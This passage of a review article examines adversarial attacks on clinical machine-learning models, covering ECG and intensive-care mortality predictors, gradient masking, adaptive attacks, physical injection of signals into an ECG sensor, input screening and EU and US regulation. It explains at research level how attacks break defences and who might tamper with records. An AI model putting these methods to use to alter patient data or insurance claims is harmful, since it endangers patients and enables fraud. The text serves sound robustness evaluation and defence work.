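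Wiedeman and Wang attribute this loss to the networks' limited capacity. To resist attacks, a network must rely on more complex patterns instead of fragile features, and a small network may be unable to fit them.

Whether adversarial training reduces errors overall depends on how common attacks are. In Wiedeman and Wang's CPSC2018 experiment, it lost 21.9 points on clean recordings and gained 7.4 under PGD at $\varepsilon=0.025$. An attacker would have to alter about three quarters of all recordings before the adversarially trained ensemble made fewer errors overall. Ma and Liang's network trained at 0.05 lost only 6.5 points on clean recordings and gained 57 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, so it would make fewer errors overall once about one recording in ten was attacked. That is still far more than any hospital would expect. Several defences avoided this trade-off at small budgets because they did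 not reduce clean accuracy.

None of these ECG studies reports calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, and their training methods give reason to expect it to be poor. Ma and Liang, Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues all repeated recordings from rare classes in training, which makes a network overestimate how common those classes are. The noise-to-signal loss pushes raw scores towards 0 and 1 without requiring them to be probabilities. Distillation at a high temperature is designed to flatten the probabilities. A hospital could recalibrate the outputs on its own patients, but an attacker could still shift a predicted risk substantially without changing the predicted class. Accuracy under attack does not measure such shifts.

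### Adversarially altered intensive-care records

Hospital records have received much less attention. In *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained mortality models on altered records from MIMIC-IV, alongside models for particle physics, weather and other tasks. Each hospital record had 153 inputs, 33 of them continuous, such as average heart rate and blood pressure over 24 hours.

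The attack picks some of the continuous inputs and replaces each with a random value from that input's distribution across the dataset. It repeats this up to 100 times and stops when the predicted class changes. Each variable keeps roughly its usual distribution, but the relations between variables disappear. A patient might get a normal systolic blood pressure with a mean pressure above it. The attack needs only the model's predictions and has no perturbation budget, so a single value can move across its entire range.

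Flek and colleagues cut the training set from 36,791 records to 9,198 to simulate scarce data, then doubled the smaller set by adding altered copies of its records with the original labels. They measured AUROC on the full, unaltered test set. Adding the altered copies raised AUROC, and the method beat most of the alternatives, including two generators of synthetic records. Only examples from LowProFool, a gradient-based attack for tabular data, did better. The paper shows the scores only in a chart.

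The experiment therefore measured ranking accuracy, not robustness. Flek and colleagues report no attack on the retrained mortality models, although they say the improvement supports their hypothesis about robustness. The gain could come from ordinary regularisation, which helps most when data are scarce, as with event merging. On the weather task and one of the physics tasks, almost every augmentation lowered AUROC.

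The labels are also harder to defend than in the ECG experiments. If the attack gives a surviving patient the blood pressure and breathing rate of someone close to death, the altered record still carries the label "survived". A model that changes its prediction may be responding correctly to the new values, and training it to ignore the change could make it less sensitive to real deterioration. Limiting the size of each change would reduce this risk, as would checking that the altered values can occur together.

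## What robustness tests measure and what they miss

Robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because an attack can miss damaging perturbations within the budget. One-step attacks can do so for a simple reason. Suppose an attacker moves an input by a distance $\delta$ in some direction, and the correct diagnosis then leads the runner-up by

$$m(\delta)=1-60\,\delta+600\,\delta^2 .$$

The network is wrong where $m$ is negative, between about 0.021 and 0.079. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM follows the slope at zero, which points toward this region, but it moves the full distance in one step and lands where $m$ is back at 1, so the diagnosis is still correct. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches a wrong diagnosis after three steps, and FGSM would also have reached one with half the budget. The event-merging experiment on hospital records used only FGSM, so its curves may miss errors of this kind.

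### Masked gradients

Sometimes the gradient is useless from the start. If a network scores the correct diagnosis 2 points above the runner-up, multiplying all its scores by 100 leaves its decisions unchanged but raises the lead to 200. The runner-up's probability is then about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient become exactly zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the input. The network looks perfectly robust, but an attacker who divides the scores by 100 will find every error that was there before.

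*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-classifier defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on such gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training proposed by Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that held up.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each input value into a string of 0s and 1s. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the value usually doesn't change the string, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues kept the true encoding for the prediction but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the claimed 50% to 0%. When the defence was combined with adversarial training, accuracy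 fell from the claimed 80% to 30%. This is worse than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to find its errors.

Clinical pipelines sort laboratory values into bins, round scores or turn measurements into word-like tokens as part of routine data processing. These steps can block the gradients that a gradient attack relies on, so the attack can fail even when the model is not robust.

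Another of the defences poses a different problem because it switches off parts of the network at random during prediction. The gradient from one random draw is of little use against the next, and the defence's original test took only a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, accuracy fell to 0%.

Signs of masking in published results include a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attack without access to the gradient beating one that has it, and random sampling finding errors that PGD misses. Masking may also be present if a larger budget does not produce more errors, or if an unlimited one does not produce errors on every input. The ECG network with Lipschitz constraints shows one of these signs, since PGD with ten times the budget still left three quarters of its diagnoses correct. But these signs are visible only if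 a study reports several attacks and budgets, and a defence can fail without showing any of them.

### Adaptive attacks

By 2020, researchers tested nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined. They chose these defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail. The thirteen included an ensemble trained for diversity and a method that uses mixup at prediction time, both closely related to methods that researchers have tried on ECGs.

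The most extreme case was a network that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input make its loss jump up and down, so the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the loss nearby. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy after adversarial training, against attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw that it succeeded only by luck. They then estimated the average slope around each input from 20,000 random perturbations per step, and 100 such steps reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

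Defences that flag suspicious inputs can fail in the same way. One of the thirteen added random noise to an input and rejected it if the scores changed too much. This caught 71.4% of standard attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for perturbations that made an image's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class and stay stable under noise. The defence detected none of them. A similar attack might get past the ECG ensembles that use uncertainty to flag recordings.

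Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so passing a standard set of attacks is not enough. A clinical study can still make its claims much easier to check by reporting:

- accuracy after increasing numbers of PGD steps, until further steps make no difference (Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000);
- several random restarts, which can often lower accuracy by 10% or more;
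- at least one gradient-free attack that queries the finished model, since perturbations borrowed from a substitute model typically succeed less than half the time;
- several budgets, including one so large that accuracy should fall to zero;
- several networks trained from different random seeds, because a single lucky run can look like a good defence;
- an attack built for the particular defence, with an account of the attempts that failed.

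The study should also combine the attacks patient by patient. Suppose one attack makes the model wrong about patients 1 to 30 out of 100, and another makes it wrong about patients 21 to 50. Each attack alone leaves 70% of predictions correct, but an attacker can use whichever works on each patient, so robust accuracy is at most 50%.

### Scores, preprocessing and units

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but hospitals act on alarms, which depend on a threshold. Suppose a model sounds an alarm at a predicted risk of 22%, and a disturbance lowers every patient's log-odds by 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% drops to about 20%. Patients who were between 22% and 43% no longer trigger an alarm, but AUROC is unchanged because the ranking is the same. An attack can also change AUROC without affecting any alarms, for example by reversing the ranking of patients whose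 predicted risks all stay between 1% and 10%. A study better reflects what a ward would experience if it fixes the threshold before the attack and reports missed deaths and false alarms at that threshold.

Preprocessing can change the result of a robustness test even if the network stays the same. Suppose a pipeline clips potassium at 6 mmol/L. If someone types 45 instead of 4.5, the network receives 6, which limits the damage. But it also receives 6 when a patient's potassium rises from 6 to 8, a level that can stop the heart. Clipping makes the model more robust to typing errors but hides an emergency it should detect. The result also depends on whether the attack comes before or after clipping, because an attack on the processed inputs can set potassium to 8, which the pipeline would have clipped to 6.

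Imputation affects how we count edits. If a laboratory measures creatinine at hour 6 and again at hour 30, carrying the first value forward fills 24 hourly inputs. Someone who alters the original entry makes one edit and changes all 24 inputs by the same amount. In an attack on the processed grid, this would count as 24 edits. Such an attack could also change each input separately, which is impossible by altering the original entry.

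Budgets in standard deviations have a similar weakness, because they depend on how well somebody cleaned the data. If a dataset has 10,000 creatinine values with a standard deviation of 1.5 mg/dL, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations allows a change of 0.15 mg/dL. Adding a single mistyped value of 999 raises the standard deviation to about 10. The same budget then allows a change of about 1 mg/dL, enough to make a healthy kidney look like a failing one.

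Converting perturbations to clinical units also helps identify those that change the correct answer. If creatinine has a standard deviation of 1.5 mg/dL, a budget of 0.3 standard deviations allows a change of 0.45 mg/dL. That is more than the rise that defines acute kidney injury, so a model that changes its prediction in response has made no mistake. The same budget allows a heart rate with a standard deviation of 18 beats a minute to move by about 5, which few doctors would care about. Setting a separate limit for each variable, in clinical units, would avoid treating these two changes as equal.

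### A blood gas that contradicts itself

Limits on single variables still allow combinations that no patient could have. The acidity of arterial blood (pH), its carbon dioxide pressure (PaCO₂) and its bicarbonate are tied together by the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation:

$$\mathrm{pH}=6.1+\log_{10}\frac{[\mathrm{HCO_3^-}]}{0.03\times\mathrm{PaCO_2}} .$$

With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and PaCO₂ at 40 mmHg, the ratio of bicarbonate to dissolved CO₂ is 20 and the pH is 7.40. If an attacker raises only PaCO₂, to 50 mmHg, the ratio falls to 16 and the pH should be 7.30, so a record that still shows 7.40 is inconsistent. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the 0.10 difference, since a 5% error in either bicarbonate or PaCO₂ changes the calculated pH by only about 0.02.

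Each of the three values would look plausible on its own. Carbon dioxide pressure and bicarbonate were among the variables that the attack on the mortality network altered most, and the attack included no check that their values were consistent with each other.

Real records contain contradictions too. A nurse may type a value into the wrong field. The bicarbonate may come from a morning blood test and the other two values from an afternoon sample, and carrying values forward then puts all three in the same hour. A model in daily use will receive such records, so a robustness test that excludes them doesn't measure how the model handles them.

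Whether to keep contradictory records should depend on what the test is for. A study of data errors should keep them, ideally as often as they occur in unaltered data. Researchers can measure this rate by calculating the pH for every real blood gas and counting how often it differs from the recorded value by 0.10 or more. A test meant to show that a model misjudges a possible patient should use only altered values that can occur together in one person. Reporting the two results separately would show how much of a model's weakness comes from impossible inputs.

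A consistency check gives a hospital some protection, but an informed attacker can get around it. To raise PaCO₂ to 50 without a contradiction, the attacker can lower the pH to 7.30 or raise bicarbonate to 30. In a record with 912 inputs, checking one equation per hour removes only 48 of the 912 directions in which the attacker can move. However, these consistent changes also describe a different patient. A pH of 7.30 with a PaCO₂ of 50 suggests that the patient has recently started to breathe too little, so a higher predicted risk may be correct. More realistic attacks can therefore make it harder to tell whether the model was wrong.

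### Natural noise on ECGs

Some researchers add disturbances like those that occur in practice instead of searching for the worst perturbation. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* (Venton, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used ECGs from 2,678 people with atrial fibrillation, a normal rhythm or a lowered ST segment (the part of the trace after the tall spike). The researchers filtered the traces, then added real recordings of slow baseline drift, electrode movement, muscle and body motion, or all of these together. The combined noise had 32% to 56% of the signal's amplitude.

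Venton and colleagues turned one lead of each ECG into two kinds of picture. A scalogram shows which frequencies are present at each moment, while an attractor plot shows the shape of the waves without the heart rate. They then took a convolutional network that had been trained on ordinary photographs, retrained its last layer, and used it to classify the pictures.

The F1 score was 0.79 for scalograms and 0.70 for attractors when the training and test ECGs were both clean, and 0.77 and 0.65 when both contained the combined noise. The network trained on clean ECGs lost up to 0.18 in F1 when tested on noisy ones, while the network trained on noisy ECGs lost less than 0.05 on clean ones. Adding realistic noise to the training data therefore gave substantial protection against that noise, with only a small loss in performance on clean ECGs.

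The protection may not extend to other noise, because all the noise came from 30 minutes of recordings. The ECGs were at least 8 seconds long, so 2,678 of them needed about six hours of noise or more, and the researchers must have used each stretch about twelve times on average. The network could have learned to ignore those particular recordings, so noise from other patients and devices would be a better test.

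### Input errors and delays in intensive care

Sung, Hahn and several co-authors from the company AITRICS ran the equivalent test on hospital records in *Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records* (2021). They trained LSTMs on about 21,700 cases from a hospital in Seoul to predict death, sepsis and acute kidney injury a few hours ahead, and validated them on 2,487 cases from a second Korean hospital. The models used 18 variables that change over time and the patient's age.

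To imitate entry errors, one study added random noise to two randomly chosen vital signs in up to 10% of the time points. The largest noise was on the scale of the variable itself. To imitate delays, the study deleted up to ten hours of two vital signs and carried the last value forward. At the highest noise level, AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.0004 for the LSTM, 0.073 for a tree-based model and 0.270 for logistic regression. Delays made almost no difference to any of the models.

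Sung and Hahn conclude that physicians can trust their model more than less robust ones, but their test is mild. It affects two of 18 variables at a tenth of the time points, or about 1% of the hourly inputs. Sung and Hahn also point out that carrying values forward changes little if a patient's vital signs are stable. The delay matters most for the few patients whose blood pressure collapses during the missing hours, and an average over all patients can hide the effect on them.

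The LSTM may also have been stable because it hardly uses vital signs. A model that ignored them entirely would score a perfect zero in both experiments. Sung and Hahn did not report how much the LSTM's predictions depend on the vital signs they disturbed, so the result is consistent both with a model that filters out errors and with one that hardly uses those variables.

### Does robustness to noise predict robustness to attack?

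A noise test can be a poor guide to how a linear model responds to an attack, because the response to noise depends on the $L_2$ norm of the weights and the response to the attack depends on the $L_1$ norm. On a 5,000-sample ECG, two linear models that respond equally to noise can differ up to 71-fold in their response to an attack.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found a closer relation among similar networks in their image experiments, where sensitivity to random perturbations was highly correlated with the error rate under PGD. But on CIFAR-10, random perturbations changed roughly 0.3% to 1% of predictions, while PGD with a similarly small budget produced errors on more than half of the images for nearly every network. A noise test might help choose between networks of the same design, but it can't show that any of them is safe from attack.

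ECG results suggest an equally wide gap. PGD cut the accuracy of Ma and Liang's ordinary 12-lead network from 80% to almost zero by changing each value by at most 1% of the lead's tallest peak. If the average amplitude of a typical ECG is a fifth of its peak, that change is at most 5% of the average amplitude. Venton and colleagues' noise was six to eleven times larger, yet it lowered their clean-trained network's F1 by less than 0.2. This comparison is only rough because the networks and inputs differed.

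Robustness to attack also doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. Noise reduced the accuracy of one of Ma and Liang's adversarially trained networks more than it reduced the accuracy of the ordinary one. Researchers need to test a model against both attacks and noise before claiming that it is robust to both.

### When the patient worsens and the prediction does not

A model does well on all of these tests when its prediction stays the same. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tests for the opposite failure by checking whether mortality models raise their predicted risk when a patient's vital signs become dangerous.

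They trained the models on the MIMIC-III benchmark and on eICU, and built 177,507 artificial records. Most started from one of five real MIMIC-III patients who had survived with healthy values. They replaced one or more vital signs with a 48-hour series around a new value, such as a very slow breathing rate, and left the rest unchanged. Other records varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves.

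Pias and colleagues made a further 12 records of gradual deterioration by starting from a healthy patient and following the gradient of an LSTM's loss. The method is close to PGD, but the changes were meant to be large and clinically important, so a robust model should change its prediction.

The table shows how often three of the models trained on MIMIC-III raised an alarm. The channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them. Pias and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using validation data. The threshold in their single-vital tests was a predicted risk of 0.22.

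| Artificial patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in a critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in a critical range | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign getting worse | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs getting worse | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The channel-wise LSTM predicted an average risk of only 0.05 for patients with very rapid breathing, and a risk between 0.01 and 0.08 for body temperatures below 34 °C. Neither LSTM responded to low oxygen saturation. The plain LSTM predicted higher risk for both very low and very high systolic blood pressure. Logistic regression can't learn this U-shaped relation from a single input, because its log-odds only rise or only fall as the input grows. A transformer responded to more conditions than the LSTM, but not to very slow breathing or high fever.

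Some predictions were also inconsistent. The LSTM gave a patient who spoke normally but didn't open their eyes or move a much higher chance of survival than a patient with the same speech and slightly better eye and movement scores. Logistic regression handled the coma scores best.

Pias and colleagues retrained the LSTM after balancing the classes with SMOTE or ADASYN, but neither method helped much. With SMOTE, the model still predicted low risk for critically high breathing rates, temperatures and blood pressures. ADASYN improved the response to high blood pressure but did poorly elsewhere. Both methods interpolate between patients already in the data, so they can't supply extremes that are missing from it. Giving deaths more weight in training also made little difference.

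### How far to trust the artificial patients

The percentages depend on labels that have not been confirmed by patient outcomes. Pias and colleagues assigned "death" to every record with a vital sign that stays in a critical range. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the records, and the labels for the rest came from published ranges. A real patient with high blood sugar for two days has a raised risk of dying, but that risk may well be below 22%. A model that raises its estimate from 2% to 15% fails this test, even though the new estimate may be right.

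A weaker requirement is that the predicted risk should go up. When six vital signs were critically high at once, the channel-wise LSTM met this requirement in more than 90% of cases and the plain LSTM in two thirds. Logistic regression lowered the predicted risk in every case, a result that is hard to attribute to the labels. For instance, it gives high temperatures a strongly negative weight, so a dangerous fever reduces the predicted risk.

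As in the blood-gas example, the altered values may not be consistent with each other. It is close to impossible for a patient who hardly breathes for 48 hours to maintain a normal oxygen saturation without machine support. Lowering systolic pressure alone can put it below diastolic pressure. Pias and colleagues found that their records with several altered vital signs were much further from the training data than the ordinary test set was, and they accept that some loss of performance is expected. They argue that the failures are still unacceptable because the conditions could occur in practice. This argument is more convincing for records where several vital signs worsen together than for those where one is extreme and the rest are perfect.

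Another limit is that the tests start from five patients, and thousands of variations on one patient are not independent tests. The 12 deterioration records also favour the LSTM, because Pias and colleagues built them by following an LSTM's gradient towards higher risk. The LSTM raised an alarm for 8 of them.

### Excessive invariance

A model can pass an attack test because it ignores information that it needs. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) called this failure excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that defences against ordinary attacks can worsen this failure in image classifiers. Networks trained, or even certified, to ignore small perturbations also ignored small changes that, according to human judges, changed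 an image's correct label.

The conflict follows from the definition of robustness. Suppose two records are within $\varepsilon$ of each other but have different correct labels. A model that classifies the first record correctly and is robust there at a budget of $\varepsilon$ must misclassify the second. In the creatinine example, the budget allowed a change of 0.45 mg/dL, and a rise of 0.3 is enough to diagnose kidney injury. Perfect robust accuracy at that budget would require the model to miss some injuries. Pias and colleagues likewise worry that smoothness constraints could make a clinical model even less sensitive to real deterioration.

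Augmentation can teach this kind of blindness whenever the altered copy deserves a new label and keeps the old one. Even plain noise does it to some extent. In a linear regression with one input, noise of variance $\eta^2$ shrinks the slope by a factor of

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\eta^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the input across patients. If the noise varies as much as the patients do, the slope halves. An error of 0.3 mg/dL in creatinine then does half the damage, but a true rise of 0.3 also moves the prediction only half as far. The model has no way to tell the two apart from that one value. It needs other evidence, such as a second measurement or a fall in urine output, and an augmentation can only help if it leaves that evidence intact.

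Researchers can detect the problem by running two tests on the same model. One measures how often small, harmless changes to the input alter the prediction, and the other measures how far the prediction moves when a patient becomes clearly sicker. A defence that lowers the first result without changing the second has improved the model. If both results fall by half, the defence has mostly made the model less responsive to changes in general. None of the augmentation or adversarial training studies on clinical data described so far reports both results.

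### When the timing of a test is itself a sign

The same problem arises with the timing of measurements, because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients died, and doctors measured lactate at least six times in 60 of them and in 90 of the 900 survivors. The risk of death is 40% among the 150 patients with frequent tests and under 5% among the other 850. The number of tests therefore gives the model a lot of information about risk, even if every lactate value is normal.

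Now suppose an augmentation deletes or merges tests at random until the two groups look alike, and keeps the labels. If the values carry no further information, the best prediction for every patient is 10%. As intended, the model's prediction no longer changes when someone divides one visit into two, but the model has also lost the information that a doctor was worried. Bahadori and Lipton's event merging avoids part of this loss by keeping a count of the original events. Bahadori and Price found that an LSTM trained on PGD examples relied less on the indicators of missing values, so adversarial training may also make models use this information less.

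Ignoring how often patients are tested can help or hurt a model's predictions, depending on where it is used. If a new protocol requires a lactate test every four hours for everyone, a model that associates frequent testing with higher risk will overestimate the risk of nearly every patient. A model trained to ignore testing frequency avoids this error, but it misses a useful warning sign in hospitals where doctors still decide case by case when to test. An attack that changes only the measured values can't reveal this difference between the models, because it never adds or removes a test.

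## What is known from real devices and hospitals

Researchers ran almost all the attacks described so far on stored data, where they could change any value. In a hospital, a measurement passes through a sensor, often a wireless link, and a database before it reaches a model, and different people can alter it at each stage.

### Who could alter a measurement, and why

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, and Chang and colleagues describe similar groups of potential attackers. The table lists them in order along the route a measurement takes.

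| Stage | Who could alter the data | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode or sensor | The patient, hospital staff, the device's manufacturer | Avoiding the cost or stigma of a diagnosis; moving up a surgery waiting list; billing for unnecessary treatment |
| Link from sensor to app or server | Criminals who exploit weak encryption or install malware | Extortion, or harm to a patient |
| Manual entries and billing codes | Clinicians and billing staff | Higher payments, or insurance cover that a patient would otherwise not get |
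| Stored records | Criminals who break into hospital systems | Ransom, or theft of patient data |
| Computer that runs the model | The company that hosts it | None obvious; researchers usually assume that it might read the data but would not alter it |

The people closest to the patient usually know the least about the model, but their lack of knowledge may not protect it from attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) attacked three image classifiers using perturbations computed on separately trained networks of the same design. Accuracy fell to 0.01% for photographs of the retina, 15% for chest X-rays and 38% for skin images. Many published medical models use a similar design.

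### The billing argument

The best-known argument that such attacks will happen is financial. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) point out that American insurers process billions of claims a year, increasingly with machine learning, and that doctors and insurers have opposing financial interests in whether a claim is approved. They put medical fraud at $250 billion and argue that many doctors already shape their inputs to suit the insurer's software. In one of their examples, a medical society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of "metabolic syndrome" rather than the syndrome itself, because insurers tend to reject claims that combine it with obesity. Following this advice changes the insurer's decision without putting a false code on the claim.

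Finlayson and colleagues expect cheating to become more technical only when simpler methods stop working. If an insurer wants a classifier to confirm that a mole needs removal, a fraudster would first submit a picture of somebody else's mole. Once the insurer checks that the picture belongs to the right patient, the fraudster would have a reason to use an adversarial perturbation. Finlayson and colleagues also describe a time-series case, in which a regulator judges a drug by readings from wearable devices before and after treatment, and the company running the trial could perturb the later readings.

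One objection is that someone who can edit a record has easier ways to profit or do harm than an adversarial attack. Chang and colleagues cite a case in which the U.S. Department of Justice charged 193 people over health-care fraud that cost $1.6 billion. A person can commit fraud without knowing anything about a model's gradients, for example by billing for services that no patient received. An attacker can also change what the data show. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) notes that one can add or remove signs of disease in an image, but that it is hard to make the result look realistic. This is mostly not a problem with a table of laboratory values, because anyone with write access can replace a creatinine of 3.0 with 0.9. An intruder who wants to hurt a patient could also change a drug dose.

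I think this objection is strong for bedside models and weaker for models that decide payments. A mortality score in intensive care rarely determines who gets paid, and a doctor may notice if it is wrong. A claims model processes thousands of cases from the same sender, so the sender could find it worthwhile to develop a way of making small changes to borderline cases that would pass an audit. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) cites a third view, that "adversarial patients" deserve more concern than deliberate attackers. These are patients whose unusual but genuine data unintentionally mislead a model.

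To guard against deliberate edits, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a device compute a hash, a short code derived from the data, when it captures a recording. Any later change to the recording would produce a different hash. This should work well for a stored ECG, which nobody has a legitimate reason to edit. It is harder to apply to laboratory tables, where staff correct mistakes and software fills gaps. Hospitals may also be slow to adopt it. The 2018 preprint notes that in 2013 most American hospitals still used a set of diagnosis codes from 1978, although a newer set had come out in 1990.

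### A signal injected into an ECG sensor

A hash computed at capture doesn't protect against an attack that alters the signal before the device records it. Ono and colleagues tested this kind of attack on hardware, and describe their study as the first to do so for ECGs. They attacked a convolutional network that sorts single heartbeats into five classes with 93.4% accuracy on test data. They prepared one signal to make any beat look like a premature beat from the heart's upper chambers, and another to make it look like one from the lower chambers. In simulation, the signals succeeded on 65% and 56% of beats, respectively.

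They then added the signals to live readings from a healthy volunteer. They made ten two-minute recordings with each signal, injecting it 40 times per recording, and ten with no signal. On average, the first signal produced about five extra false beats of the intended type per recording and the second about three, so roughly 8% to 12% of injections succeeded.

The result for the upper-chamber signal is also unclear. The network mistook about 12 of the volunteer's roughly 150 normal beats for upper-chamber beats without an injection, and about 16 with the injections. Ono and colleagues don't report how much the recordings varied, so part of the increase could be chance. The three false lower-chamber beats are better evidence, because the network reported none without the injection.

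A few false beats may not change a patient's treatment. Ono and colleagues explain that single premature beats from the upper chambers are mostly harmless, but three or four in a row are more worrying. If each injection succeeds independently 12.5% of the time, the chance of three successes in a row among 40 consecutive beats is only about 6%.

The attack also required full knowledge of the network and a wired connection to the measuring equipment, and it left disturbances that a specialist could spot. Ono and colleagues conclude that the most plausible attacker is a member of hospital staff with access to both the device and the model's details. The experiment shows that a perturbation can survive a real sensor and its filters, but it used only one volunteer and one network, so it can't show how often the attack would work on patients.

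### Screening the inputs

A hospital that can't prevent tampering could try to detect it before the data reach the model. In *RADAR*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) built a detector for the MIMIC-III mortality data that Sun and colleagues had prepared. They trained a second network on unaltered records to compress and rebuild each record. An altered record should be harder to rebuild because it departs from the patterns the network has learned. The detector raises an alarm if the rebuilt record differs too much from the original, if the mortality model's prediction changes too much between the two, or if its prediction for the rebuilt record is too uncertain.

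The detector caught more than 90% of the adversarial examples at thresholds chosen to let 95% of unaltered records pass. It caught fewer when the perturbations were small, and even fewer when Wang and colleagues changed the attack to keep the altered values closer to the original record. Uncertainty about the rebuilt record contributed most to detection.

Wang and colleagues also report that the detector raised accuracy on attacked records above accuracy on unaltered ones. This is partly because they reversed the model's prediction whenever the detector raised an alarm, which restores the right answer if an attack has flipped it. A hospital could hardly change a patient's prediction from "survives" to "dies" because a record looked suspicious.

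In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied connected monitoring, in which a sensor sends readings through a phone to a model that may recommend, for example, an insulin dose. They assumed that an attacker can change readings on the way to the phone. They used glucose readings from 12 people with diabetes, mortality data from MIMIC and sepsis data from a public collection of intensive-care records.

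Elnawawy and colleagues simulated an attack on every patient, measured its impact over time and divided the patients into a more vulnerable and a less vulnerable group. They trained detectors only on the less vulnerable group, using both unaltered and attacked records. They reasoned that these patients' data are more regular, which makes tampering easier to detect.

Recall (the share of attacks caught) was on average 16.2% higher under a black-box attack and 3.93% higher under FGSM, a white-box attack, than with detectors trained on unaltered data from everyone. These are relative gains, so a 16.2% rise would take a recall of 0.50 to 0.58. The black-box average covers nine combinations of dataset and detector. One of them, on the mortality data, improved by 89.8%, while the other eight improved by about 7% on average.

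That large gain came from an unusually easy test. The attack set pacemaker rates to between 150 and 200 beats a minute, while the highest rate in the original data was 130. A rule that flags anything above 130 would have caught every change without a false alarm. Most of the white-box gain came from a detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data. That detector's precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks) fell from 0.60 to 0.39. Under PGD, the new method's average recall was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 for detectors trained on attacked and unaltered records from all patients.

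Elnawawy and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector or adapt to it. They acknowledge that an informed attacker could weaken the attack to make detection less likely. Adaptive attacks have defeated other detectors in this way, so recall against an attacker who knows how the screening works may be much lower than reported.

Screening has a practical advantage over adversarial training because it leaves the model unchanged. A hospital could add it to a model that it bought and can't retrain, with no loss of accuracy on the records that pass. But someone has to deal with the alarms, and almost all of them will be false if attacks are rare. A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so a detector that flags 5% of normal readings would raise about 14 false alarms daily.

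A detector trained on the less vulnerable patients may also flag sicker patients' real readings as tampering, because in the diabetes data the less vulnerable group included the people with the highest shares of normal glucose values. Elnawawy and colleagues found similar recall in both groups, but they don't report false alarms for each group separately. An adversarially trained model may respond too little to real deterioration, but it still produces a prediction for every patient.

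### The incident record

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an adversarial attack on a clinical model in use. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of none in health care, and the Berkman Klein Center, where two of them worked, wrote that adversarial examples had not yet had much impact outside research. Later studies, including Ono's and Elnawawy's, still base their warnings on experiments and hypothetical attackers.

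This absence makes it unlikely that such attacks are a common cause of obvious harm, but it is much weaker evidence that they never happen. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a successful perturbation looks like ordinary noise or model error. Few people would compare the input with an earlier copy, even if one existed.

A systematic check would be more informative. If a hospital compared 3,000 stored ECGs with hashes taken at capture and found no differences, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its ECGs had changed since capture. No hospital appears to have published such a check. Even if one found no changes, tampering could become more common later, because the incentives to tamper will grow if insurers and regulators rely more on models.

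### What EU and US rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers accidental errors and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs, and the one on attacks requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to threats including data poisoning and adversarial examples.

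These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists individually, such as emergency patient triage. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety law, a group that included medical devices when the Act was adopted.

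US law requires makers of connected medical devices to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they have addressed cybersecurity. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) recommends penetration tests and tests with malformed or unexpected inputs. These mainly check whether software crashes or lets an intruder in, whereas an adversarial ECG is a valid file that the software processes normally. The agency's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) addresses such inputs more directly. It lists model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to cause wrong predictions, among the threats that manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

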